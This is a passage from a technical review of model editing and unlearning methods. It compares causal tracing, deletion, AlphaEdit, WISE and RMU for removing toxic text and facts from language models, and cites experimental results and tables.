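In the worked example on deletion, a canned response changed the model's next-word probabilities more than twice as much as a plausible alternative did, which suggests that canned responses should raise perplexity more. They did with edits to several traced layers, where perplexity was 105.63 with a canned response and 98.88 with a tailored first word. With edits to several random layers, however, the canned response gave the lower perplexity, 106.06 compared with 129. With edits to several random early layers, the two were equal. With edits to a single layer, the canned response gave higher perplexity in the traced and random early layers and lower perplexity in the random layers.

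The prediction probably fails because the example concerns a single prompt. Across 1,298 prompts, one shared target may require less total change to the weights than many different first words. The tailored words also came from ChatGPT, and GPT-2 XL may have given some of them nearly as low a probability as "Sorry".

### Deletion and editing on 100 prompts

To compare editing directly with deletion, Das and colleagues used about 100 randomly selected prompts, with a canned response as the target of the edits.

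| Method and layers | Perplexity | Toxic | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit, random early layers | 133 | 27.25% | 3.19 |
| Delete, random early layers | 125.94 | 19.41% | 3.69 |
| Edit, traced layers | 105.63 | 31.27% | 3.29 |
| Delete, traced layers | 102.38 | 22.25% | 3.82 |

Deletion did better than editing on all three measures, whichever layers it changed. Its advantage in toxicity was about 8 points in random early layers and 9 points in traced ones. The standard error of these differences is between about 2 points, if the 1,000 continuations per method are independent, and about 6 points, if the ten continuations of each prompt carry no more information than one. Both advantages would be clear if the continuations were independent, but continuations of the same prompt tend to resemble each other. Deletion's advantage is therefore likely but not certain, and the gap of less than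 3 points between deletion in random layers and deletion in traced layers could easily be chance.

The table has no row for the unmodified model, and the 62.86% from the full set can't serve as a baseline here. Editing the traced layers to produce a canned response left 53.42% of continuations toxic on the full set but only 31.27% on this subset. Either the 100 prompts happened to be milder, or MEMIT works better with 100 simultaneous edits than with 1,298. The results therefore don't show that deletion reduced toxicity from 62.86% to 22.25%.

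The perplexities have a similar problem. The two figures for editing, 133 and 105.63, are identical to those from the full set, so Das and colleagues probably reused them. If the deletions covered only 100 prompts, they may have done less damage simply because they changed less. The coherence scores favour deletion by about half a point, and they avoid this problem if the rated continuations came from models with the same number of changes.

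In their abstract, Das and colleagues compare deletion in traced layers with editing in random early layers, which changes both the method and the layers. The table also includes editing in traced layers, so the two effects can be separated. Moving the edit from random early to traced layers lowers perplexity by 27.4, which is most of the total improvement, but raises toxicity by 4 points. Switching from editing to deletion within the traced layers lowers perplexity by another 3.3 and toxicity by 9 points, so the improvement in toxicity comes entirely from deletion. Deletion also accounts for 0.53 of the 0.63 points gained in coherence.

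These results have a narrow scope. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and was not trained to refuse requests, and the researchers tested only the prompts they had edited. They also measured perplexity on text they had selected because it drew toxic continuations. MEMIT attaches its changes to phrases from those same prompts, so the damage there could be much greater than on ordinary writing. The perplexity of 102 is therefore weak evidence of how well the model can still do ordinary tasks, such as writing a recipe.

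### When the strength of the KL penalty varies

Das and colleagues also ran editing and deletion with KL penalty weights from 0 to 0.09 and plotted toxicity against perplexity for each run. Deletion gave the better trade-off in the traced layers, as in the table. Editing gave the better trade-off in random early layers, although in the table deletion has both lower perplexity and lower toxicity for those layers.

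The two results can both be correct because the table contains only one setting of each method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a different KL weight brought the edit in random early layers to a perplexity of 115 and a toxic share of 18%. Editing would then beat the deletion in the table, and the table's edit would simply have used a poorly chosen weight. The two methods' curves of toxicity against perplexity could also cross, so that deletion is better for a developer who accepts a perplexity of 126 and editing is better for one who needs 110 or lower.

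The table therefore supports a claim about only four particular runs. The plot is more relevant to a developer, who would try several settings before choosing a method, but it still depends on which random layers the researchers drew. Deletion's advantage on the traced layers is the study's best-supported result, because the table and the plot agree on it. The study doesn't establish which method is better for random early layers.

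Das and colleagues conclude that tracing is more informative for deletion than for editing. A plausible explanation is that tracing finds the states that raise the probability of the toxic word, and deletion lowers that word's probability. A replacement edit has to raise the probability of another word, which may depend on other layers. Direct tests of this idea on facts have given discouraging results.

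### Does tracing show where to edit facts?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, took 652 facts that GPT-J could complete correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect in different layers, then used ROME to write a false answer into one layer at a time. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in probability it achieved:

rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

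Here P is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.2 to 0.92 scores 0.72 / 0.8 = 0.9.

Edits did not score higher in layers with a strong tracing effect, as they should have if tracing showed where to edit. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit score was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

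The choice of layer may matter less than one would think from the 94.7%. The average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so much of the variation probably comes from that layer. Even so, tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit, because many facts had their strongest tracing effect outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, and the usual edits still worked on them. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others.

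They then tried variants of the task that resemble tracing more closely. One variant, fact erasure, lowers the probability of the true answer without specifying another, as Das and colleagues' deletion does for toxic words. Across all the variants and four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. They found a clear relationship only when they edited the model's response to a noisy input like the one used in tracing, an edit with little practical use. Repeating the main test on GPT-2 XL led to the same conclusion as on GPT-J.

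For facts, then, tracing is no better a guide to which layer to edit for deletion than for replacement. Toxic text could differ, and Hase and colleagues warn that other kinds of knowledge may show other trends. They asked whether the trace of an individual fact predicts the best layer for editing that fact, whereas Das and colleagues averaged the traces of all their prompts and edited the same six layers for every prompt. An average could be a sensible default even if individual traces are unreliable.

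Individual traces look unreliable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes three sentences about the Eiffel Tower that should all lead the model to "Paris", but tracing pointed to a different layer for each (16, 12 and 20). These are only a few examples, but the variation matters to a developer who wants an edit to hold when a user rewords the prompt.

Averaged results are also mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing with edits across layers in two models that generate text by filling in masked words, LLaDA and Dream. In LLaDA, tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, and edits worked well across a much wider range of layers than tracing suggested.

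### Finding a good layer by other means

A developer can also choose which layer to edit by testing each one. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited facts in GPT-2 XL and two larger models, one layer at a time. Editing the same well-chosen layer for every fact usually worked nearly as well as choosing the best layer for each fact. The good layers were largely the same across datasets but differed between models. A developer could therefore find a good layer with a small sample of edits and use it for the rest, but would need to repeat the search for each new model.

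They also propose a faster method, which looks at how training on the old answer and training on the new one would change each layer's weights. It picks the layer where the dot product of the two gradients is largest. On WikiBio, a set of biographical texts, edits to GPT-2 XL had the following accuracy:

| How the layer was chosen | Accuracy of the new text |
|---|---|
| Causal tracing | 68.9% |
| Gradients | 74.8% |
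| Best single layer for the whole test set | 82.6% |
| Best layer for each item | 89.0% |

Random layers did worse than traced ones in a further comparison, so tracing has some value here, though it is not the best available guide. The gradient method doesn't carry over directly to deletion, because it needs a new answer to compare with the old one. Trying different layers works for both editing and deletion, and for toxic text the developer could score each layer on toxicity, coherence and perplexity at the same time.

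### Knowledge planted in known weights

None of these experiments explains why traced layers give disappointing results. Tracing might find the wrong place, or there might be no single right place to find. To separate these explanations, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, planted knowledge in known locations in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using the invented authors from TOFU.

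1. They fine-tuned all of a model's weights on the authors it should keep.
2. They taught it the remaining authors by training only a random 10% of the value vectors in its MLPs.
3. They made it forget those authors by changing either the same 10% or a different random 10%.

The comparison between the two locations covered the whole course of unlearning, because a method can look better at one moment just because it has forgotten more or less by then. The score is the area under a curve of retained against forgotten knowledge. With NPO on Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.619 when unlearning was applied to the right weights and 0.625 when it was applied to the wrong ones. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures of success, none of the 16 comparisons showed a significant difference (the smallest p-value was 0.31). Five runs per condition could miss a small advantage, but not the large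 one that the case for localisation depends on.

*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design and reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers planted personal details of invented people in known weights of two OLMo models, using separate weights for the details to be forgotten and those to be remembered. They applied a simple form of gradient ascent, with an extra loss on the retain set, only to the weights holding the details to be forgotten. This removed email addresses about as well as SimNPO, a newer variant of NPO, which was allowed to change any weight. It also preserved more of the other knowledge, and fewer addresses came back after further training. For phone and driver's licence numbers, the two methods resisted further training equally well.

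The results conflict less than they seem to, because Lee and colleagues varied only the location, while Boglioni and colleagues compared methods that also differ in their loss. Boglioni and colleagues did not test their simple method on randomly chosen weights, so they can't attribute its success to location alone. Their models also make localisation unusually useful, because a change confined to the forget weights cannot alter the weights that hold the other people's details. In the models that Lee and colleagues used, the knowledge to be kept could be in any of the weights. Ordinary pretraining doesn't sort text into separate weights either, so their results are probably the better guide to a model like GPT-2 XL.

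The choice of location may also matter less when the edit is better. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness, which, like toxicity, is a general behaviour rather than a single fact. An earlier method had picked out 16 of a 7-billion-parameter model's 1,024 attention heads and made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to their outputs. The method worked much worse on 16 random heads. But when Wang and Veitch optimised the change for each set of heads, the random heads often did as well as the chosen ones. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time, and five of these single-head edits worked as well as fine-tuning across the whole model.

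This suggests another reading of the results for toxic text. Das and colleagues used one algorithm, designed for editing facts, in every set of layers. Differences between the layers may show only where that algorithm works best, and another algorithm could reverse their ranking.

Some evidence still favours careful localisation. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited facts in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Fine-tuning only the parts selected by causal tracing often worked no better than fine-tuning the whole model. Edits to the MLP layers where the model first looks up an attribute of the subject, such as an athlete's sport, held up better when the researchers asked multiple-choice questions or retrained the model on some of the old facts. Guo and colleagues believe that causal tracing tends to select the later parts that turn this attribute into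 an answer, so an edit can block the answer and leave the attribute in place. It is unknown whether toxic continuations have a comparable lookup stage, since they seldom depend on a named subject.

### Where toxicity appears in newer models

Das and colleagues located toxicity in the early layers of one old model. Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, examined five newer models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. For each layer, they compared the average activity on toxic and neutral prompts, and how strongly each kind of prompt affected the gradients.

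Qwen2.5-1.5B showed the strongest differences in MLP layers 1 to 5 by the activity measure. The five MLP layers ranked highest by the gradient measure were among the first six in TinyLlama, but were layers 19 to 23 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B. The Llama result shows that Beniwal and Singh's summary, that toxicity is concentrated in early MLP layers, doesn't hold for every model. A developer therefore can't assume that the six layers used in GPT-2 XL are the right ones in another model.

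These measures also capture something different from causal tracing. A toxic prompt already contains offensive words, so a layer that responds to it may only be detecting them. Das and colleagues traced how a harmless-looking prompt leads to a toxic continuation, which may involve different layers.

Beniwal and Singh then edited the layers selected by the gradient measure, using a form of deletion in the weights. They took the difference between the average toxic and average neutral inputs to a matrix, and changed the matrix so that it subtracts this difference when an input resembles the average toxic one. The table shows results for MLP layers, with perplexity measured on Wikipedia text. PolyGuard is an automatic safety classifier.

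| Model | Layers edited | Strength | Unsafe by PolyGuard | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 | 2 | 28.2% → 24.8% | 29.91 → 30.65 |
| TinyLlama | 10 | 2 | 44.6% → 29.8% | 17.59 → 19.45 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10 | 5 | 44.8% → 38.2% | 18.19 → 35.80 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10 | 20 | 39.8% → 0% | 22.17 → 9,297 |

The two edits at strength 2 lowered the unsafe share and raised perplexity only slightly. On Qwen, the edit at strength 5 lowered the unsafe share by less than 7 points and nearly doubled perplexity. The strongest edit to Llama gave it a perfect safety score but left it unable to write, as Beniwal and Singh acknowledge. On Gemma, an equally strong edit to ten layers raised perplexity to 1,745 and the unsafe share by 21 points.

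The design of the edit may explain some of this damage. Toxic and neutral sentences share commas, grammar and most of their words, so their averages are likely to be similar, and the edit would then also change neutral text. Beniwal and Singh, however, expect neutral inputs to stay unchanged because they should not resemble the average toxic input. In ProFS, Uppaal and colleagues avoided this effect on neutral text by removing the component that toxic text shares with ordinary text.

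Some evidence suggests that the part of the layer edited matters. In both TinyLlama and Llama-3.2-3B, edits to MLPs lowered the unsafe share by about 6 points, while edits to attention modules at similar depths raised it by about 4. The main results show that editing the selected layers can reduce toxicity, but they include no edits to randomly chosen layers, so they don't show that the selection was necessary.

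### An experiment that would settle the question

To test whether layer choice matters for toxic text, a researcher would have to vary the layers and keep everything else the same. She could trace the toxic continuations in a current open model to identify a block of layers, then compare it with 20 other blocks of equal length. For each block, she would run both a replacement edit and a deletion at a range of strengths. She would measure toxicity on new prompts and on rewordings of the edited ones, the coherence of the continuations, and perplexity on ordinary text. She would take the same measurements on the unmodified model as a baseline.

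She could then compare the blocks at equal perplexity, so that a weak edit isn't mistaken for a precise one. If tracing were uninformative, the traced block would rank first among the 21 only about 5% of the time. Running the comparison separately for editing and deletion would also test Das and colleagues' idea that tracing helps one more than the other.

Experiments on layer choice should also control for depth. Measurements on TinyLlama and Llama-3.2-3B suggest that tracing might identify early layers in one model and late layers in another, in which case the researcher should include both models. If the traced block outperforms other blocks in both models, its success can't be due to being near the input or near the output, but if it does so only when it is late in the network, its position can probably explain the result.

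If editing the traced blocks works no better than editing the others, a researcher could investigate why by planting toxicity in known layers. Following Lee and colleagues, the researcher would train only a few layers of a model to produce a set of toxic continuations, then try to delete them in those layers and in others. If deletion works better in the trained layers, location matters and tracing fails to find it. If deletion works equally well elsewhere, a developer can choose layers by testing them, without finding where the toxicity is stored.

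## Whether the result depends on the kind of behaviour

Das and colleagues found that deletion did somewhat better than editing on toxic text in GPT-2 XL. Developers may also want to remove a fact, dangerous knowledge or something the model learned recently, and the same method may not suit all of these. A fact usually has a named subject and one right answer, so a developer can list the questions that would elicit it. Dangerous knowledge spans a whole field, so no list of questions can cover it completely. Toxic text seldom has a named subject or a single answer to block.

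### Deletion as an edit towards a refusal

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing as Unlearning*, argue that deletion is only a special case of editing. Let X be the questions whose answers should disappear. The two tasks then differ in one line:

editing: the model gives the new answer on X, and its original answers elsewhere

unlearning: the model gives anything but the old answer on X, and its original answers elsewhere

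If the new answer is "I don't know", a successful edit also satisfies the second definition. Li and colleagues call this refusal the "empty set" response because it contains no information about the subject.

However, the second definition is so loose that a wrong answer also satisfies it, as does a different insult in response to a toxic prompt. Li and colleagues also name a stricter ideal, a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data. They argue that a refusal meets this ideal too, since chat models typically admit when they don't know something.

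A model trained without the data would not always refuse to answer questions about it. One example comes from the TOFU benchmark, which consists of questions about invented authors. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hossain and Kagal, 2025) reports results for a Llama-2-7B model trained on 90% of the TOFU questions and then tested on authors it had never seen. Its answers had a ROUGE score of 0.408. This score is the share of the words in the correct answer that also occur in the model's answer. For example, if the correct answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", the same sentence with "Science Fiction" would score 0.9, while "I don't know" would score zero. A model fine-tuned to refuse scored only 0.053, so the model that had not seen these authors was probably guessing. TOFU training consists of confident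 answers about authors, which may encourage guessing, so an ordinary chat model might refuse more often.

A refusal can also reveal that something was removed. Li and colleagues illustrate their idea with a model that apologises for being unable to name the president of the United States. If the same model names other presidents, a user can infer that somebody removed this one. With personal data, such a refusal could confirm that the model once held information about a particular person. Removing toxic text rarely carries this risk, because its absence doesn't reveal anything private.

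### AlphaEdit, WISE and GRACE

Li and colleagues tested ROME and MEMIT along with three newer editing methods designed for long series of edits. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, keep MEMIT's keys and values but treat old knowledge differently. MEMIT weighs damage to old facts against success on new ones, whereas AlphaEdit permits only changes that leave the old facts alone. If the columns of K₀ are the keys to protect, AlphaEdit computes a projector P such that, for any change Δ to the weight matrix W,

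ΔPK₀ = 0, and therefore (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

Suppose that ordinary text uses only keys along (1, 0), and that adding a new fact with the key (0.6, 0.8) requires raising one output by 4. The smallest weight change that does this is (2.4, 3.2), but it also raises the output for the ordinary key (1, 0) by 2.4. AlphaEdit would use (0, 5), which adds 0.8 × 5 = 4 for the new fact and nothing for the ordinary key. This is a larger weight change, and AlphaEdit couldn't edit a fact whose key lay along (1, 0).

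Among the permitted changes, AlphaEdit chooses the one that minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and values of the new facts, and Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. The three terms fit the new facts, keep the change small and protect the earlier edits. Hardly any direction in a real model is completely unused, so AlphaEdit treats directions that the protected keys barely use as free. Like MEMIT, it estimates the old keys from Wikipedia. After 2,000 edits to LLaMA-3 8B with AlphaEdit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% with MEMIT.

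Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, avoid damaging the old weights by editing a copy. They duplicate the second MLP matrix W of one fairly late layer, train only the duplicate W′, and choose between the two for every question x. The model uses the copy if

‖a(x)(W′ − W)‖ > ε

where a(x) is the input to the matrix, so the left side measures how differently the two matrices would respond. Training makes this difference large for edited questions and small for unrelated ones, and ε is the smallest value among the edited questions. The original matrix, with the old answer, stays in the model.

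GRACE, an older method, leaves the weights unchanged. It stores entries for the edited questions and swaps in a replacement hidden state when a new question matches an entry. The method works poorly when questions are reworded. After 100 edits to Llama-2-7B, GRACE scored 0.96 on the edited questions and 0.15 on paraphrases, while WISE scored 0.90 and 0.81.

### Pretrained and fine-tuned facts

Li and colleagues compared these methods on two kinds of knowledge. For pretrained facts, they made models forget 40 of TOFU's 217 questions about real authors and the world. For recently learned facts, they used PISTOL, a set of 400 questions about invented sales and employment contracts. They fine-tuned the models on all 400 and then made them forget 20. Every edit aimed at a refusal. One score combines forgetting with retention:

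score = 1 − ROUGE on the forget set + ROUGE on the retain set

A perfect score is 2. A model that has forgotten nothing scores about 1, as does a model that can no longer answer anything. The table compares AlphaEdit and WISE with two fine-tuning methods. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

| Method | Target | Llama2-7B, pretrained | Llama2-7B, fine-tuned | Mistral-7B, pretrained | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned |
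|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | Refusal | 1.61 | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.07 |
| WISE | Refusal | 1.48 | 1.26 | 1.08 | 1.31 |
| DPO | Refusal | 1.09 | 1.68 | 1.40 | 1.06 |
| Gradient difference | Nothing | 1.32 | 1.55 | 1.52 | 1.54 |

On Llama2-7B, the ranking of methods on pretrained facts reverses completely on fine-tuned ones, with the two editing methods falling from the top to the bottom. Li and colleagues conclude that editing is a strong option for unlearning, especially for pretrained knowledge.

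The reversal provides little evidence on whether replacement works better than deletion, because the best method in both Llama2-7B columns teaches the model to refuse. The preprint of *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the loss for its DPO method as the ordinary training loss on "I don't know" answers plus the same loss on the retain set. Unlike standard DPO, this method doesn't compare preferred and rejected replies. AlphaEdit and this version of DPO therefore both aim to produce refusals, but AlphaEdit makes a localised change to the model while DPO fine-tunes it.

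On Mistral-7B, gradient difference did best on both kinds of facts. The preprint adds results for pretrained facts in Llama3.1-8B, where AlphaEdit scored 1.33 and gradient difference, which removed almost nothing, scored 0.97. Editing did best on pretrained facts in two of the three models. On fine-tuned facts, gradient difference beat both editing methods in both models tested.

AlphaEdit's lead on Llama2-7B also depends on how many pretrained facts the model has to forget. With 20, 40, 60 and 80 facts, AlphaEdit scored 1.55, 1.61, 1.58 and 1.64, while gradient difference scored 1.44, 1.32, 1.64 and 1.60. The main comparison used 40 facts, where gradient difference scored lowest. AlphaEdit's advantage is clearer on reworded questions. When GPT-4 rephrased the 40 questions, the ROUGE score for the forgotten answers rose from 0.08 to 0.14 after AlphaEdit and from 0.30 to 0.42 after gradient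 difference.

Li and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit does worse on fine-tuned facts because models store them differently from pretrained knowledge. A more specific possible explanation is that AlphaEdit's protected keys come from Wikipedia, so they don't cover the invented contracts that the model should remember. When Llama2-7B had to forget 40 contract questions instead of 20, AlphaEdit reduced ROUGE on the remaining contracts to 0.01, but ROUGE on real-world facts was still 0.73.

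However, DPO produced the same two figures without protecting any keys. The contract questions are very similar, and Llama2-7B may have been unable to refuse some while answering the rest. On Mistral-7B, AlphaEdit removed the real-world facts as well, with ROUGE falling to 0.02. To save computing power, Li and colleagues estimated AlphaEdit's protected keys from 1,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, so the protection may have been weaker than its designers intended.

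### One refusal for several questions

ROME and MEMIT failed on both kinds of facts, leaving models that could answer almost nothing. Li and colleagues remedied this by joining several forget questions into one prompt and editing the model to answer the whole prompt with a single "I don't know". This works only because many questions can have the same refusal as their answer. Joining 80 questions in groups of five reduced the number of edits to 16. Both methods then scored above 1.6, up from about 1.0 with separate edits and about level with AlphaEdit and gradient difference.

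The result depended heavily on group size. Groups of two left 40 edits, which still broke the model. With groups of ten, the model kept its other knowledge but also most of the answers the edits were meant to remove. A developer could try the same approach with a canned response to toxic prompts, which would also reduce the number of edits.

Automatic scores don't measure the quality of the new answers, so Li and colleagues also asked 20 people to rate them from 1 to 5. The raters judged only answers in which they agreed that the fact was gone. For trustworthiness, meaning that an answer doesn't mislead the user, WISE averaged 2.93, DPO 2.56, AlphaEdit 2.01 and gradient difference 1.55. AlphaEdit had the best automatic score on these facts and DPO the worst of the four, but the raters found DPO's answers more trustworthy. For example, a model edited with AlphaEdit replied "204 years ago"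 when asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, which the automatic scoring counts as perfect forgetting because the answer shares no word with "Jane Austen".

The ratings for WISE and AlphaEdit come from versions whose editing targets were refusals the model had written for each question, naming the book or person involved. This made the refusals more relevant and improved results on reworded questions, but WISE removed less knowledge when tested on the original questions, where ROUGE rose from 0.26 to 0.46. The best average rating was only about 3 out of 5, so editing a model to give a refusal doesn't guarantee that it will produce a sensible one.

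### "Dummy", incorrect and avoidant answers

Refusals are only one possible replacement. Hossain and Kagal compared three targets for the TOFU questions about a tenth of the invented authors, using Llama-2-7B:

- the single word "dummy"
- an incorrect answer in the same form as the correct one, such as another book title
- an avoidant answer, written by GPT-4, which admits to knowing nothing about the author and offers a fact about someone else

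They applied each target with ROME, WISE and IKE (In-Context Knowledge Editing). IKE places examples before the user's question. Some state the new answer, some reword the question, and some show a similar fact that should stay the same. IKE is a special case because it doesn't change the weights, so it is in effect an elaborate prompt.

TOFU's two main measures are forget quality and utility. Forget quality is the p-value of a test that compares how the edited model and one trained without the forgotten authors divide probability between correct and incorrect answers. Zhang and colleagues also used this p-value, and a model passes if it is above 0.05. Utility is the harmonic mean of three measures of performance on the remaining authors, real authors and world facts, so one very low score pulls the whole figure down. The model trained without the forgotten authors has a utility of 0.614.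 Each cell below gives forget quality, then utility.

| Target | ROME | IKE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dummy" | 0.121 / 0.153 | < 0.001 / 0.338 | < 0.001 / 0.610 |
| Incorrect answer | Model broke down | 0.249 / 0.473 | < 0.001 / 0.603 |
| Avoidant answer | Model broke down | < 0.001 / 0.452 | < 0.001 / 0.612 |

Only two settings pass the test. ROME with "dummy" loses three-quarters of the reference model's utility, and IKE with incorrect answers loses about a quarter. After the ROME edits, ROUGE on questions about real authors was 0.126, compared with 0.923 for the reference model, and the model typically answered questions it was meant to forget by repeating the word "dummy". It still passes because the test compares only probabilities, not the text the model writes.

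IKE's result fits the idea that a model without the data would guess. With incorrect answers as the target, its ROUGE score on the forgotten authors was 0.424, close to the reference model's 0.408. IKE failed the test with avoidant answers as the target, and so did a fine-tuning method that teaches refusals. By this standard, a plausible wrong answer is closer than an admission of ignorance to what a model without the data would produce. But it also misleads the user, which Li and colleagues asked their raters to penalise.

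IKE removes nothing from the model. Anyone who can run the weights without the added examples gets the old answers back, so IKE does not help a developer who publishes a model. Hossain and Kagal point out this limit themselves.

The WISE column shows high utility largely because WISE left the model's answers as they were. In this set-up, the edits never affected the generated text, and ROUGE on the forgotten authors stayed above 0.96. Li and colleagues saw WISE change the answers when they used the same software library, so the result probably reflects the implementation more than the method.

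Hossain and Kagal conclude that editing can make a model forget better than established unlearning methods can. None of the four established methods they compared passed the test for forgetting, but they didn't include NPO, which passed the same test in Zhang and colleagues' work when combined with a loss on the retain set.

### Toxicity and dangerous knowledge

All the experiments so far concern questions with definite answers. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, compared dangerous knowledge with toxicity in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They started from RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which minimises

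‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

Here h is the hidden state of the changed model, h₀ is the hidden state of the original, u is a random direction of length 1, and c sets how far to push. The first term pushes the changed model's states on unwanted text towards a meaningless point, and the second keeps its states on ordinary text where they were.

For dangerous knowledge, Atil and colleagues replaced both distances with cosines, so that only the direction of a state matters, and let the training process adjust α. When they tried an objective of this kind on toxicity, it lowered toxicity by only 2–3%. They then designed another loss for toxic text. At each of nine layers, they trained a probe to tell toxic from harmless text, which gives a toxic direction d for that layer. The first term of the loss became

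the sum over the nine layers of (h · d)²

This is zero when the hidden states have no component along any of the nine directions. The method resembles ProFS, but it trains the model to avoid the toxic directions instead of projecting them out of the weights. It lowered toxicity by 6–24%.

Atil and colleagues compare methods by multiplying a score for removal by a score for general knowledge, which is MMLU accuracy rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. For example, a model with 30% toxic output and 62.5% on MMLU scores 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. They measure dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on subjects such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. They measure toxicity by running a classifier on the model's continuations of the hardest prompts in RealToxicityPrompts.

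| Model | Toxicity: original | Toxicity: RMU | Toxicity: probe loss | Knowledge: original | Knowledge: RMU | Knowledge: cosine loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

RMU didn't improve any model's toxicity score, while the probe loss improved all four, though only slightly for Mistral and Qwen. Atil and colleagues attribute the difference to how models represent toxicity. In Llama3.1-8B, the toxic directions at most pairs of layers have a cosine similarity below 0.5, so the direction changes between layers. RMU pushes hidden states at one layer towards a random point without targeting toxicity specifically, and later layers may still produce it. Factual recall seems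 to depend on more stable locations, which would make disrupting one location more effective.

The table supports this explanation only in part. RMU hardly improved the score for dangerous knowledge either, except on Mistral, so its weakness isn't specific to toxicity. The probe loss also differs from RMU in two ways, because it has a meaningful direction and acts on nine layers. When Atil and colleagues applied the probe loss to only one or two layers of Llama3.1-8B, toxicity stayed near its original level, and it fell further on average with three or more. The number of layers may therefore matter as much as the form of the loss. They report no test of the probe loss on dangerous knowledge, so it's unclear whether each objective suits only its own task.

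Results vary between models as much as between tasks. The cosine loss scored zero on dangerous knowledge in Llama3.1-8B, probably because general knowledge fell to the level of guessing. For toxicity, the final value of α was 78 for Mistral and 0.41 for Olmo, a 190-fold difference. Copying the setting from one model to another would either remove hardly any of the behaviour or badly damage the model.

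### Conditions for choosing a method

A localised edit towards a refusal is a reasonable first attempt at removing a limited number of pretrained facts, provided the model suits the method. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed AlphaEdit's editing scores for 2,000 edits on the three original models and found that it also worked on Qwen2.5-3B. On Phi-3 and Gemma-2, the edited models preferred the new answer in fewer than half of cases. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that these models arrange or rescale their MLP outputs in ways that break AlphaEdit's assumptions. After 5,000 edits, even the models on which AlphaEdit had worked well preferred the new answer only about half the time.

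The developer should also read what the edited model writes. Suresh and Hariharan found that the text was incoherent after 2,000 edits, even though the probabilities of the new answers matched those in the original paper. They couldn't tell whether the problem was in the method or its published code.

For recently learned facts, fine-tuning with a loss on the retain set has better support. Gradient difference was the only method in the main comparison to score above 1.5 on PISTOL in both models. It still scored above 1.5 in both when the number of contract questions to forget doubled to 40, whereas DPO's score on Llama2-7B fell from 1.68 to 1.01. A developer who still has the model from before fine-tuning can also repeat the fine-tuning without the unwanted examples, as with OLMo 2.

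Whether a refusal or a wrong answer is better depends on the purpose. If the model has to behave like one that never saw the data, a developer has some reason to prefer plausible wrong answers, since IKE passed the TOFU test only with those. Developers who want users to trust the model have reason to prefer refusals, because raters scored the refusals from WISE and DPO above the output of gradient difference.

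For toxicity, the best evidence among these studies favours suppressing toxic directions in several layers at once, as the probe loss does. Neither Li and colleagues nor Hossain and Kagal tested their editing methods on toxic continuations. AlphaEdit's success with facts is not a good reason to expect the same with toxicity, where there is no single old answer to replace. A developer would need to test AlphaEdit on new toxic prompts.

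## Whether lower toxicity scores show that the behaviour was removed

Studies of toxic text mostly use a classifier to judge it, because people can't read thousands of continuations. But a text can be inoffensive because it is meaningless. If editing breaks a model so that it answers every request with "Car. Car. Car. Car", its toxicity score falls to nearly zero.

Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) give that reply as an example in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*. They call the problem pseudo-detoxification and found that it was common after replacement edits.

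### Repetition after replacement edits

Dong and colleagues edited six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters using two methods, DINM and FT-M. DINM trains a single layer to refuse. FT-M fine-tunes on harmful requests paired with safe replies, without first looking for a toxic layer. The requests came from the SafeEdit benchmark.

Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the replies as safe or unsafe, and a separate program flagged a reply if one token dominated it, if repeated token sequences made up most of it, or if it ended in a loop. Dong and colleagues designed the program's rules to catch only extreme cases, so it doesn't flag nonsense that doesn't repeat itself.

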